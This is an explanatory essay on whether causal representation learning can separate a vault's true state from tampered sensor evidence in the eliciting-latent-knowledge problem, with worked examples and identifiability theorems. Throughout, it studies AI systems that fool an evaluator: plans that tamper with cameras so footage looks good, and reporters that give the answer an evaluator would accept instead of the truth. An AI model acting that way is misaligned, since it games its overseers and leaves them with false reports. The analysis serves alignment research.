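# Whether causal representation learning assumptions can separate world state from sensor evidence

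## World state, sensor evidence and two maps that could report on them

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning and statistics that tries to recover hidden causes from high-dimensional data such as images or gene readings. Eliciting latent knowledge is a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The problem is how to extract information that a model may hold about the world but that its users cannot see for themselves.

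A model that predicts what a camera will show may also represent what is happening in front of the camera. Usually the two agree. When someone has tampered with the camera they differ, and a method for reading answers out of the model may then report what the camera shows instead of what is happening. Causal representation learning has theorems on when data are enough to distinguish hidden variables. Whether those theorems help here depends on their assumptions, which are easiest to examine against one worked example.

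### The SmartVault

The example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It describes the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

The predictor at the core of that system takes the camera footage so far and a planned sequence of actions, and forecasts the footage that would follow. People rate such forecasts, another model learns to imitate the ratings, and a search procedure goes through many action sequences to find one whose predicted footage would be rated highly. Nobody has to understand the plan, and many of the plans are far too complicated for a person to follow.

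This search favours plans whose predicted footage looks good. One plan keeps the robber out, another lets him swap the diamond for a replica, and a third leaves a screen showing a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. The predicted footage shows a diamond in all three cases. More cameras would help, and ARC supports adding them, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan might make their footage look good too.

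ARC proposes using the predictor's internal computation to find out what is happening in the vault. The predictor could hardly forecast what a blocked camera will show unless that computation represented the blockage. The developers add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "is the diamond in the room?". They train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. For example, a weak AI system might run the vault in ways that people can follow, with any attempt at tampering obvious to them. The developers hope that a reporter that answers correctly on these easy cases will also do so on the hard ones.

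### What causes what

The argument mainly uses three variables. The world state, W, is the fact in question, here whether the diamond is in the vault. The sensor evidence, S, is what the sensors show. Tampering, T, is any change to how the sensors respond to the world state. Putting a replica on the pedestal counts as tampering even though it leaves the camera alone, because the footage no longer depends on where the real diamond is.

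Now draw an arrow from each cause to its effect. W and T both have arrows into S. The planned actions can move the diamond and can also interfere with the camera, so they have arrows into W and into T. The human's belief has arrows from S and from the actions, which the human can see, and from nothing else. Whatever the human concludes about the diamond has to come through the footage and the list of actions. (ARC also describes a robber who fixes the camera first and steals only if he can do it undetected, which would add an arrow from T to W. That complication matters a good deal later on.)

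Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built a version of the vault in code. Their vault is a Python list that initially contains a Diamond object. Code from a "protector" and a "robber" alters the list, and then three measurements are taken: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector's code adds a rock as hard as a diamond and overwrites the functions that produce the other two measurements. The robber's code removes the diamond, but all three measurements still come out positive. Here W is whether a Diamond object remains in the list, so the experimenters, unlike the owner of a real vault, can compute it and compare it with S.

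Tampering need not be deliberate, either. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, draw causal graphs of this kind for a system that answers questions about the weather from station reports. In their example, the anemometer, which measures wind, jams and from then on reads "no wind" whatever the weather. In this report's terms, the jam is a case of T.

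Their graphs also show why training is difficult. Friedl and colleagues call a variable latent for someone who cannot observe it directly, and the relevant person here is the one asking the questions. Developers cannot score an answer against a variable that is latent for them, so in the vault no arrow runs straight from W to the training score. The reporter's ordinary labels come from a person's judgement of the footage.

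### Two reporters

ARC uses Bayes nets to describe the possible reporters. A Bayes net is a graph whose nodes are uncertain quantities and whose arrows show which quantities depend on which, together with the probabilities needed to infer some nodes from others. Suppose the predictor works by inference in such a net. It fixes the nodes for the earlier footage and the planned actions, computes the joint probability distribution of all the other nodes, and outputs the part that concerns the later footage. If the forecast shows a diamond only because a robber will have tampered with the camera, those other nodes must represent the tampering. The human also has a Bayes net, with different nodes.

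The direct reporter, which ARC calls the direct translator, reads the predictor's nodes for the room and translates them into the human's nodes. In ARC's example, the predictor might have one node for each point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The human might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The reporter would loop over the points until it found the diamond, then check which of the human's values covers that point.

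The human simulator does not use the nodes for the room. It copies across only the earlier and predicted footage and the actions, then runs the human's own inference on them and answers with whatever a person would conclude.

In symbols, let $z$ be the predictor's internal state and $a$ the planned actions. Write $\hat W(z)$ for the part of $z$ that represents the world state and $\hat S(z)$ for the footage, including the forecast. Then

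$$R_{\text{direct}}(z) = \tau\big(\hat W(z)\big), \qquad R_{\text{human}}(z) = \beta\big(\hat S(z), a\big),$$

where $\tau$ translates the predictor's terms into human ones and $\beta$ is the inference by which a person gets from footage and actions to a belief. With a predictor that has the room right, the answers to "is the diamond in the vault?" come out like this:

| Diamond | Camera | Footage | Direct reporter | Human simulator |
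|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the vault | Working | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Gone | Working | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Gone | Blocked by a screen, in plain view | Someone sets up a screen, then a diamond | No | No |
| Gone | Altered in a way no person could detect | Diamond | No | Yes |
| In the vault | Altered in a way no person could detect | Empty pedestal | Yes | No |

Training cases resemble the top three rows, where people can tell what happened. Both reporters answer those cases correctly and earn the same score, so we cannot tell from the score which of them training will produce. Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this. The bottom row is less odd than it looks, because in some of the test stories that Roger and colleagues generated, an outside party interferes with the measurements to make a success look like a failure.

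The direct reporter can still be wrong. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it gives the value that the system's own model makes most probable. The direct reporter is honest in this sense, so if a trick makes the predictor wrong, the reporter's answer will be wrong too.

ARC itself says that tidy Bayes nets are a simplification. A real network probably uses a mix of heuristics and several kinds of model. ARC argues that a method that works for real predictors should also work for this simple one, so failure on the simple one is informative. That seems a fair defence of the simplification, but the definition of the direct reporter also assumes that there is a $\hat W(z)$ to read, and recent evidence suggests some caution about that.

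In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three systems (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM) that learn a compact internal state and forecast how it changes under actions. The tasks were simple simulations, such as a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. They call a model faithful if its internal state preserves the full state of the environment and evolves in step with it under the same actions. None of the three was faithful, although some of them solved their tasks well, so good performance is poor evidence that a model's internal state preserves the world state. With images as input, forecasts for the cart and pole drifted from the true course within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. Separate decoders could still recover positions from the internal state with low error in most conditions, but they did worse on velocities. Whether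 a diamond is in a room is more like a position than a velocity, so the result is less bad for the vault example than it first seems.

### The vocabulary of causal representation learning

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) points out that most research on causality starts with the variables already given. A medical dataset, for example, has columns for smoking and cancer. Camera footage contains only pixels, with no variable for the diamond, and causal representation learning tries to discover such missing variables.

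*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) describes the usual set-up, in which a function turns a small number of hidden variables, which the dataset does not record, into a much larger number of observed ones. In the vault, W and T are both hidden variables. The function is called the mixing function, and in the vault it includes everything that turns the diamond's position and the camera's condition into footage, such as light, lenses, electronics and any screen in the way. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) makes the standard assumption that the mixing function is invertible, so different hidden states always give different observations. A perfect fake screen would violate this assumption because the footage would be the same with or without the diamond.

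An intervention is a change from outside to the mechanism that sets a variable. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, explain that the field applies interventions to hidden variables and not to the observations because changing a single pixel is rarely meaningful, whereas rotating the object in the picture is. Tampering needs its own variable for the same reason. The theorems do not allow a blocked camera to be treated as an intervention on the footage, so T has to be one of the hidden causes.

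A perfect intervention cuts the variable off from its usual causes. If a guard tosses a coin each morning to decide whether the diamond will be in the vault, and nobody else can get at it, then W no longer depends on robbers or locks. A soft intervention changes the mechanism but may leave the dependence in place. A better lock makes theft rarer, but W still depends on whether a robber turns up. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes soft interventions as often more realistic and notes that in practice several mechanisms may change at once. For example, a power cut could disable both the lock and the camera.

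An environment is a dataset collected under one setting of the mechanisms, such as a month of footage with the old lock or with the new one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that all environments share one mixing function and differ only through interventions on the hidden variables. They do not assume that anyone knows which variable an intervention targeted.

The remaining issue is identifiability, which requires most of the work. Ng and colleagues call two models observationally equivalent if they give the same distribution of observations in every environment. A hidden variable is identifiable if it is the same in all equivalent models that satisfy the assumptions, up to a stated set of harmless changes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues treat as harmless any reordering of the variables that respects the causal graph and any invertible rescaling of each one separately. In the vault example,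 a successful recovery might return two unnamed variables, one of which is near 3 when the diamond is present and near −8 when it is gone.

A small calculation shows what failure looks like. Moran and Aragam use the classical linear model, in which the observations are $x = Bz + \varepsilon$, with hidden variables $z$, a matrix $B$ as the mixing function and random noise $\varepsilon$. If the hidden variables are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, then for any rotation $P$

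$$Bz = (BP)(P^{\top}z),$$

and the rotated variables $P^{\top}z$ are independent standard normals as well. The rotated model fits the data exactly as well as the true one. Suppose W is how far the diamond sits from its pedestal and T is how far the camera points off target, both on that standard scale. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with $(W+T)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(T-W)/\sqrt{2}$. Each of these mixes theft with tampering, and neither of them says whether the diamond has moved. More footage of the same kind would not help at all.

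### Why the approach looks promising, and what it has to pass

Moran and Aragam distinguish the goal of generating realistic data from the goal of getting the hidden variables right. A predictor is trained for something close to the first goal, and the rotation shows that it can succeed without achieving the second. The goal of causal representation learning is to recover the hidden variables themselves, largely without labels. Observational data alone are not enough for this, but Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, prove that under mild assumptions the causal variables can be recovered from pairs of observations taken before and after random interventions of an unknown kind.

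A method that recovers causes from their effects is attractive for the vault because its owner lacks labels. People can label the easy cases, and they label them from the footage. The method would need the right kind of variation, rather than someone to label every clip with whether the diamond was really there and whether the camera was working. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists the kinds of variation the field uses, including interventions, paired data, order in time and multiple views of the same scene. A vault with many cameras, a clock and an AI system constantly trying out actions seems to have plenty of all of these.

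Plenty of variation may still be the wrong variation, though. A claim to have separated the world state from the sensor evidence has to pass four checks:

1. The data determine W. Two situations that differ in whether the diamond is there must differ somewhere in the material that the method works from, whether that is the footage or the predictor's internal state.
2. Tampering and real change vary independently. If every theft on record came with a blocked camera, and every blocked camera with a theft, a single variable could stand for both.
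3. Someone can name the recovered variable. A list of causes in no particular order does not answer a question about a diamond until somebody knows which entry is the diamond.
4. Some intervention makes the two reporters disagree, and someone labels it correctly. This takes an independent label, one whose source does not pass through the sensor evidence that may be false. ARC considers having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the onlookers. That person then supplies the label, because they know what they did to the camera.

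## Why equal training behaviour leaves the choice between the two maps open

A short proof shows that adding more easy cases does not break the tie between the direct reporter and the human simulator on those cases.

### Equal answers give equal loss

Let $x$ stand for everything a reporter receives on one training case: the predictor's internal state, the planned actions and the question. Let $y$ be the label. A loss function $\ell$ turns an answer and a label into a penalty, and training looks for a reporter with a low average penalty. Suppose the two reporters agree with probability one on the training distribution:

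$$\Pr\big[R_{\text{direct}}(x) = R_{\text{human}}(x)\big] = 1.$$

Then $\ell(R_{\text{direct}}(x), y)$ and $\ell(R_{\text{human}}(x), y)$ are the same number with probability one, and so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(R_{\text{direct}}(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(R_{\text{human}}(x), y)\big]$$

for every loss function of this form. Drawing more samples does not break the tie. Each sample has probability zero of separating the reporters, so the probability that any of $n$ samples separates them is at most $n \times 0 = 0$.

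The argument holds for any $y$, so better labels on the same clips would not help. An expert who knows where the diamond is will give both reporters the same mark, because both gave the same answer. Better labels can help only on cases where the answers differ.

The argument assumes that the loss depends only on the answers, so it doesn't cover a penalty on the reporter's size or running time. It also assumes that the two reporters' answers match exactly. If one gave "yes" a probability of 99.9% and the other 99%, a loss that scores probabilities would distinguish them. Christiano and colleagues suggest a loss that penalises an answer only when a person judges it unambiguously worse than some alternative. They intend this to stop the human simulator from gaining an advantage by copying arbitrary features of human answers, but it also ignores small differences in probability, so the two reporters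 would again have the same loss.

### A vault with numbers

Let $W=1$ mean that the diamond is in the vault and $S=1$ that the footage shows a diamond. The diamond is there 90% of the time. With a working camera ($T=0$), the footage matches the vault, so $S=W$. With an altered camera ($T=1$), the footage shows a diamond whether or not one is there, so $S=1$. The human believes the footage. Assume also that the predictor represents $W$ correctly, so the direct reporter has something accurate to read.

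If nobody tampers with the camera during training, the footage always matches the room and the reporters agree on every sample. Now let someone alter the camera in 5% of cases, independently of whether the diamond is there:

| Camera | Diamond | Share of cases | Footage | Direct reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | In the vault | 85.5% | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Working | Gone | 9.5% | Empty | No | No |
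| Altered | In the vault | 4.5% | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Altered | Gone | 0.5% | Diamond | No | Yes |

The reporters disagree only when the camera is altered and the diamond is gone, which happens in $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.5\%$ of cases. In nine out of ten tampering cases, the diamond is still there, so the fake picture is correct and the reporters agree.

The disagreement rate of half a per cent is a poor guide to how often the reporters would disagree once the system is in use, because the search favours plans that look good on camera. If every plan it chose altered the camera, and thefts stayed at 10%, the reporters would disagree on 10% of cases. The rate would be higher if the altered camera made theft easier.

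If the labels come from someone who sees only the footage, the disagreements also favour the wrong reporter. That person labels the bottom row "yes", so the human simulator makes no errors, while the direct reporter is marked wrong on 0.5% of clips, or about 50 in 10,000, even though it has the diamond's location right. More data makes this worse because a larger set is more likely to contain at least one of these clips, and with 1,000 clips the chance is already 99.3%.

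This can happen even with a careful labeller. When the footage shows a diamond, the probability that the diamond is really there is $0.9/0.905$, or about 99.4%, so someone who knew all the odds in the table would still answer "yes" every time. Random slips matter much less, because if the labeller presses the wrong key on 2% of clips, both reporters' error rates rise by nearly the same amount and their order stays the same.

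If the labels follow $W$, the two maps' scores are reversed. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the clips in the bottom row have the correct label. The direct reporter's error rate is then $0.005(1-q)$ and the human simulator's is $0.005q$, so the direct reporter has the lower error rate only if more than half of those clips are labelled correctly.

Christiano and colleagues think that if training otherwise favoured the direct reporter, and 10,000 examples were enough to learn it, training could tolerate such labelling errors at a rate well below one in 10,000. The vault's rate is 50 in 10,000. One of their remedies is an AI critic that points out ways a label might be wrong, so that the person declines to label doubtful clips. That would remove the 50 bad labels, but it would leave only clips on which the reporters agree, so the two would again do equally well in training. Christiano and colleagues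 treat labelling errors as the smaller problem because training might produce the human simulator even with perfect labels.

### Honesty, truthfulness and the evaluator

Friedl and colleagues formalise this argument as theorems. They use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with three kinds of node: chance variables for facts about the world, decisions, and utilities for the training score. An arrow into a decision shows what information is available when a system makes it. In the vault example, the decision is the answer about the diamond. The score depends on that answer and on the verdict of an evaluator, who sees the footage and the actions but not the room.

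A change in circumstances, such as a rise in tampering from 0% to 5%, appears in the diagram as a new probability distribution for one or more variables. The paper defines an agent as a map from such distributions to policies, and calls it robustly capable if the policy it gives for each distribution gets the highest possible expected score. The definition includes systems that only answer questions.

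Rewarding someone for true answers encourages honesty even if they are sometimes wrong. The paper gives the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are 99% accurate. When he passes on a mistaken call, he is honest but not truthful. If he is paid for each decision that an infallible video review later shows to be correct, his best policy is still to report what he thinks is most likely.

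Theorem 4.1 shows that if the agent's observations leave only one possible value for the variable in question, then beyond some level of capability the agent's best guess is always right, so honest and truthful policies are the same. The proof uses an earlier result, by two of the same authors, about when capable agents must have accurate causal models. It implies that the agent's model assigns the true value a probability of at least $1 - O(\delta)$, where $\delta$ is how far the agent's expected score falls short of the best possible. Once that probability passes one half, the true value must be the best guess.

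The condition on observations is hard to meet. A system that saw only the footage in the numerical vault example would fail it, because footage showing a diamond still leaves a 0.6% chance that the diamond is gone. It would honestly answer "yes", as the human simulator does. The direct reporter in the table did better only because its predictor had a correct $W$ by assumption.

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators that make mistakes a system can learn to predict. A mistake is learnable, in the paper's sense, if on some training distribution the agent's information supports different best guesses about the truth and the evaluator's verdict. The bottom row of the table is an example if the system can detect the tampering. Since the score rewards agreement with the evaluator, the best policy gives the evaluator's answer, and every robustly capable agent is therefore dishonest. Friedl and colleagues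 call such an agent an evaluation simulator. The human simulator is the special case in which the evaluator is a person, so replacing the person with an automatic checker would not avoid the problem.

That conclusion depends on the agent having exactly the best policy. A reporter that was right about the diamond in every case would lose only half a per cent of the available score in the vault. That is excellent by ordinary standards, but it is not optimal, so Theorem 5.1 does not cover it. The theorem shows the direction of the training pressure, but pressure this weak may not determine what a real network learns.

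Theorem 5.2 removes the mistakes from training. The evaluator is right on every training distribution and wrong on at least one distribution outside them. The paper's example is a human engineer who correctly labels pieces of code as working or broken, but who would miss a subtle fault planted by an adversary. Consider two possible goals for an agent trained on those labels:

- give the answer that is most probably true;
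- give the answer that matches the evaluator.

Both goals have the same optimal policies throughout training. An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere is therefore robustly capable on the training distributions, but it goes wrong on the planted fault. If the training strategy does not favour one robustly capable agent over another, it may produce this one.

Economists and statisticians have scoring rules that make it worthwhile for a forecaster to report their true beliefs, but Friedl and colleagues explain why these rules do not avoid the result. A scoring rule works when the forecaster expects a reward that depends on the outcome. But the reporter also has to be honest after training, when nobody will check or reward its answer.

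### How much the premises carry

The paper's abstract states the result more strongly than Theorem 5.2 does, claiming that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent. The theorem also requires indifference, which scoring only behaviour does not guarantee. Two training runs with the same labels and loss could differ in architecture or optimiser, and the theorem does not rule out that one of them would reliably arrive at the direct reporter.

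The definition of indifference makes the premise weaker still. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Under this definition, the theorem means that developers who cannot rule out any robustly capable agent also cannot rule out the evaluation simulator. This is useful, but it does not give the probability that training will produce the simulator. The substantial part of the proof is showing that the simulator remains a candidate even with perfect feedback.

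A second assumption is that the agent's model and the true model of the environment use the same variables. Real predictors may not satisfy this. The predictor with a node for each point in space, for example, has none for the diamond's location. The assumption is harmless for Theorem 5.2 and arguably strengthens it, because the ambiguity remains even when no variables need translating. Theorem 4.1 is a positive result, so the assumption matters more there. The paper raises the problem of what an honest answer would be when a question concerns something with no counterpart in the system's model.

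The theorems also limit developers to feedback that does not check an answer against the agent's beliefs or the room itself. A reporter reads the predictor's internal state, but an ordinary training score checks only the reporter's answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest getting feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal computation. Causal representation learning also relies on more than answers. Its assumptions concern the hidden variables themselves, so a tie in score between two sets of answers does not refute its theorems.

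*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses only feedback on outputs but varies its quality. It trains a language model under different levels of oversight, conditioning the model on each level, and aims at deployment to draw on what the model knows about an "ideal" evaluator. Applied to the vault, the method might use labels from people who see one camera, then three, then ten. A reporter that always imitated the person with one camera would then do badly. But if some trick fools all ten cameras, "what is true" and "what someone with slightly better cameras would conclude" could still fit every training case equally well, and the labels don't determine which of them the ideal evaluator stands for.

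### Whether training favours one of them anyway

The natural reply is that training is not indifferent. Some functions are easier for a network to represent or quicker for it to compute, and developers can strengthen such a preference by adding a penalty. Christiano and colleagues consider training that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(R(x),y)\big] + \lambda\,\Omega(R),$$

where $\Omega$ measures some property of the reporter other than its answers, and $\lambda$ sets how much that property counts. When the answers tie, the reporter with the smaller $\Omega$ wins for any positive $\lambda$. A strong enough preference can also outweigh some bad labels. In the numerical vault with 5% tampering and labels from the footage, the direct reporter wins if $\lambda(\Omega_{\text{human}} - \Omega_{\text{direct}})$ is greater than 0.005.

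The difficulty is finding a property on which the direct reporter reliably does better. Christiano and colleagues reject a penalty as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails, because they want a method that works in the worst case. Their counterexamples are theoretical, with no estimate of how often they would arise in training.

Penalising complexity might favour the direct reporter over the human simulator. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it. The direct reporter only has to specify what each human concept corresponds to in the predictor. That seems simpler, and it should be simpler still if developers train a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. They could penalise the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, or limit complexity less directly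 by stopping training early.

But the size of the human simulator depends on the human's model, which stays the same when the predictor grows, while the direct reporter may have to grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, the direct reporter has to define "person in the room" through several layers of physics, and that definition may eventually be longer than a description of how people reason.

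The report makes this precise with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The humans see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the counts by a few kinds of object, such as one that moves diagonally and one that flickers. To find an object, the direct reporter needs its exact pattern of cells, so the description it has to store grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The human simulator needs only the rules by which objects appear, move and collide, and the report argues that these grow more slowly. For large enough objects, the human simulator is the simpler of the two. (The physical world is finite, as the report concedes, so this particular argument cannot be pushed indefinitely.)

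A predictor that forecasts human behaviour probably already contains a model of people. This makes the problem worse, because a reporter could easily reuse that model to simulate a human. Christiano and colleagues do not rely on this possibility, since a reporter that could not reuse the model could still learn its own.

The direct reporter takes less computation time than the human simulator. The human simulator has to run inference in the human's model to answer even one question, while the direct reporter can look the answer up because the predictor has already done the inference. This advantage might grow with the predictor's size, since a bigger predictor does more computation that the reporter can reuse.

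Looking things up takes time, though. If the predictor has $10^{13}$ nodes, an answer may depend on a great many of them, and reading them all could take longer than running a fairly small human model. The direct reporter is most likely to be faster if inference in the human's model is hard. Such inference is hard in general. For example, nobody can infer an original message from a well-encrypted one in reasonable time. But the human simulator needs to solve only the problems on which a failure would lower its score, and both reporters may fail equally on an encrypted message.

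For the penalty to work, the training questions would have to include inference problems that are hard for the human's model and on which direct translation saves more time than any other shortcut. Christiano and colleagues say they cannot rule out that such a dataset exists, and they consider this approach much more promising than the complexity penalty.

**Dependence on downstream variables.** The predictor works out what will happen in the room before it forecasts the footage. A reporter that needs the finished forecast looks suspicious, since the direct reporter can read the earlier nodes for the diamond. The proposed penalty therefore counts all the computation needed to produce whatever the reporter reads. It also counts the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the raw inputs and repeating the predictor's work.

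Suppose a robber takes the diamond and puts up a fake screen, which later rips in view of the camera. The direct reporter can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The human simulator can't answer until the rest of the forecast is available, since its answer depends on whether the screen will rip.

The counterexample is the robber from the previous section who alters the camera first and steals only if he can do so undetected. Once he has altered it successfully, the footage will show a diamond whatever happens, so the human will believe the diamond is there, but whether it will be is not yet settled. A reporter can therefore save time by stopping at the first good argument that either the diamond will be in the vault or the human will think it is. When the camera works, the two usually go together, so the shortcut loses no accuracy in training, and it only has to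 save time on some training cases to be worth learning. In the robber's case, a reporter using this shortcut outputs that the diamond is safe, even if he goes on to steal it.

All three counterexamples depend on scale. If the predictor is small, its concepts may be easy to translate and its nodes quick to read, and computing an extra node takes little compute. The direct reporter could then score better under every penalty. As the predictor grows while the human's model stays the same size, the human simulator may begin to score better instead, and the training answers would not show when this happened. A developer who found that a penalty produced the direct reporter on a small predictor would have good evidence that it works for small predictors, but much weaker evidence that it works for the large ones whose plans people cannot follow.

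## What identifiability theorems require and what they return

Causal representation learning relies mainly on changes in the distribution of observations across settings. It needs these changes because observations from a single setting do not determine the hidden variables when the mixing function may be nonlinear, even if those variables are independent of each other.

### One setting is not enough

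*General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) traces this result to Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019). A small example shows why it holds. Let W be the diamond's distance from its pedestal, and let B be a sensor's bias, the amount that tampering or a fault adds to its reading. Suppose W and B are independent, and transform each to follow the standard normal distribution.

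We can plot each clip as a point (W, B) and rotate it about the origin by 90 degrees times the square of its distance from the origin. Points at the same distance turn by the same angle, and the joint standard normal density is constant at each distance, so the distribution is unchanged and the two new coordinates are again independent standard normals. But the first new coordinate is −B at distance 1 from the origin and −W at distance √2. Anyone who read that coordinate as the diamond's position would be reading the sensor's fault in some clips and the diamond's position in others.

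The twisted variables explain the footage perfectly, because a mixing function can undo the twist and then do whatever the true one does.

Identifiability is easier to establish when the mixing is linear. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) note in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* that independent component analysis, a classical method for unmixing signals, has had an identifiability theorem for the linear case since 1994. The theorem requires the hidden variables to be independent and at most one of them to be normal. When the mixing can be nonlinear, non-normality doesn't rule out the twist, which works for any continuous distribution after the initial stretching.

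Causal links between the hidden variables make them harder to identify. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that a single dataset often doesn't determine the direction of a causal link, even when every variable is visible. If thefts and camera faults tend to occur together, the footage alone may not show which causes which. When the variables are hidden, any model in which one causes another can be replaced by a model with independent variables that fits the data equally well, because its mixing function includes the causal link.

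A network trained on one setting could still learn the right variables. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) limits the impossibility to cases without additional information or inductive biases, which are a learning method's built-in preferences for some solutions over others. But if such a preference led the network to the right variables, its fit to the data would give no reason to believe that it had found them.

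### Two sensors, worked through

A change of setting can supply the missing information, and two sensors are enough to show how. Let W and B be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The first sensor reads $S_1 = W + B$ and the second reads $S_2 = W$. In matrix form,

$$\begin{pmatrix} S_1 \\ S_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} W \\ B \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

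where $\Sigma_0$ is the covariance matrix of the readings. The column (1, 1) shows how W moves the two sensors, and the column (1, 0) shows how B does.

The 45-degree rotation from the first section gives a rival model, with hidden variables $(W+B)/\sqrt2$ and $(W-B)/\sqrt2$. Its columns are $(\sqrt2,\, 1/\sqrt2)$ and $(0,\, 1/\sqrt2)$, and its covariance matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

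This again equals $\Sigma_0$. If W and B are normal, the means and covariances determine the whole distribution, so the rival fits everything these sensors could record in this setting.

Now collect a second dataset in which the diamond moves around more, so that W has variance 4 and nothing else has changed. Then collect a third in which W is back to normal and B has variance 4. The covariance matrices are

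$$\Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and subtracting the original gives

$$\Sigma_W - \Sigma_0 = 3\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_B - \Sigma_0 = 3\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each difference has rank one, so it is a single column times its own transpose, up to scale. The two columns are (1, 1) and (1, 0), which match the true ones up to scale. Unmixing the readings with these columns gives $W = S_2$ and $B = S_1 - S_2$.

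The rival can explain the new datasets too. On that explanation, the second dataset arose because both hidden variables went from variance 1 to variance 2.5 and, together with that change, acquired a correlation of 0.6. This is mathematically possible, but it violates the assumption that each new dataset comes from a change to one hidden variable. The theorems below rely mainly on this assumption.

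The example also assumed that W and B are independent. Without that assumption, another model can produce the same covariances. Suppose the first sensor has no bias and correctly measures another quantity $R$, which W influences, with $S_1 = R$ and $R = W + N$, where $N$ is noise of variance 1. For example, $R$ could be the warmth of a lamp that brightens as the diamond moves. This model reproduces $\Sigma_0$, and also $\Sigma_W$ when W has variance 4. Changing W alone therefore cannot distinguish a biased sensor of W from an accurate sensor of something else.

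It also reproduces $\Sigma_B$ if the third dataset came from a soft intervention that raised the variance of $N$ to 4 and left $R$ dependent on $W$. A perfect intervention on $R$ would have removed that dependence and made the two readings uncorrelated, so the off-diagonal entries would be 0 instead of 1. The three matrices therefore rule out the lamp only if we know that the third intervention was perfect.

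Both difficulties are general. Squires and colleagues prove that, in the linear setting, distinct models can fit all the data if even one hidden variable has no intervention of its own. Buchholz and colleagues show that when every intervention changes only the noise, as the one on the lamp did, any causal graph is compatible with the observations.

### The theorems side by side

Each theorem has to restrict something, and the main options are how hidden variables produce observations (the mixing function) and how they influence each other. Squires and colleagues restrict both to linear functions. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023) keeps the mixing linear but allows the hidden variables to influence each other nonlinearly. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) assumes a polynomial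 mixing function and almost nothing about the hidden variables. Buchholz and colleagues leave the mixing nearly unrestricted but assume that the hidden variables are normally distributed and influence each other linearly. The remaining theorems restrict neither and require more data instead.

In the table, "baseline" means a dataset with no intervention. All the mixing functions are injective, so no two hidden states give the same observations. "Smooth" means that a mixing function and its inverse are differentiable.

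| Work | Mixing | Hidden model | Interventions needed | Knowledge of targets | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | Baseline and one perfect per variable | One target per dataset, identity unknown | Variables up to order and scale; graph |
| Varici and colleagues, 2023 | Linear | Sufficiently nonlinear | Baseline and one perfect per variable | One target per dataset | Variables up to order and scale; graph |
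| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | Unrestricted | Baseline and one per variable that holds it at a constant | One target per dataset, identity unknown | Variables up to order, shift and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Smooth | Linear with normal noise | Baseline and one perfect per variable | Targets unknown, baseline known | Variables up to order and scale; graph |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | Smooth | Any, if not fine-tuned | Baseline and one perfect per variable | Targets unknown, baseline known | Variables up to order and rescaling; graph |
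| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | Smooth | Any | Two different perfect ones per variable | Known which two datasets share a target | Variables up to order and rescaling; graph |
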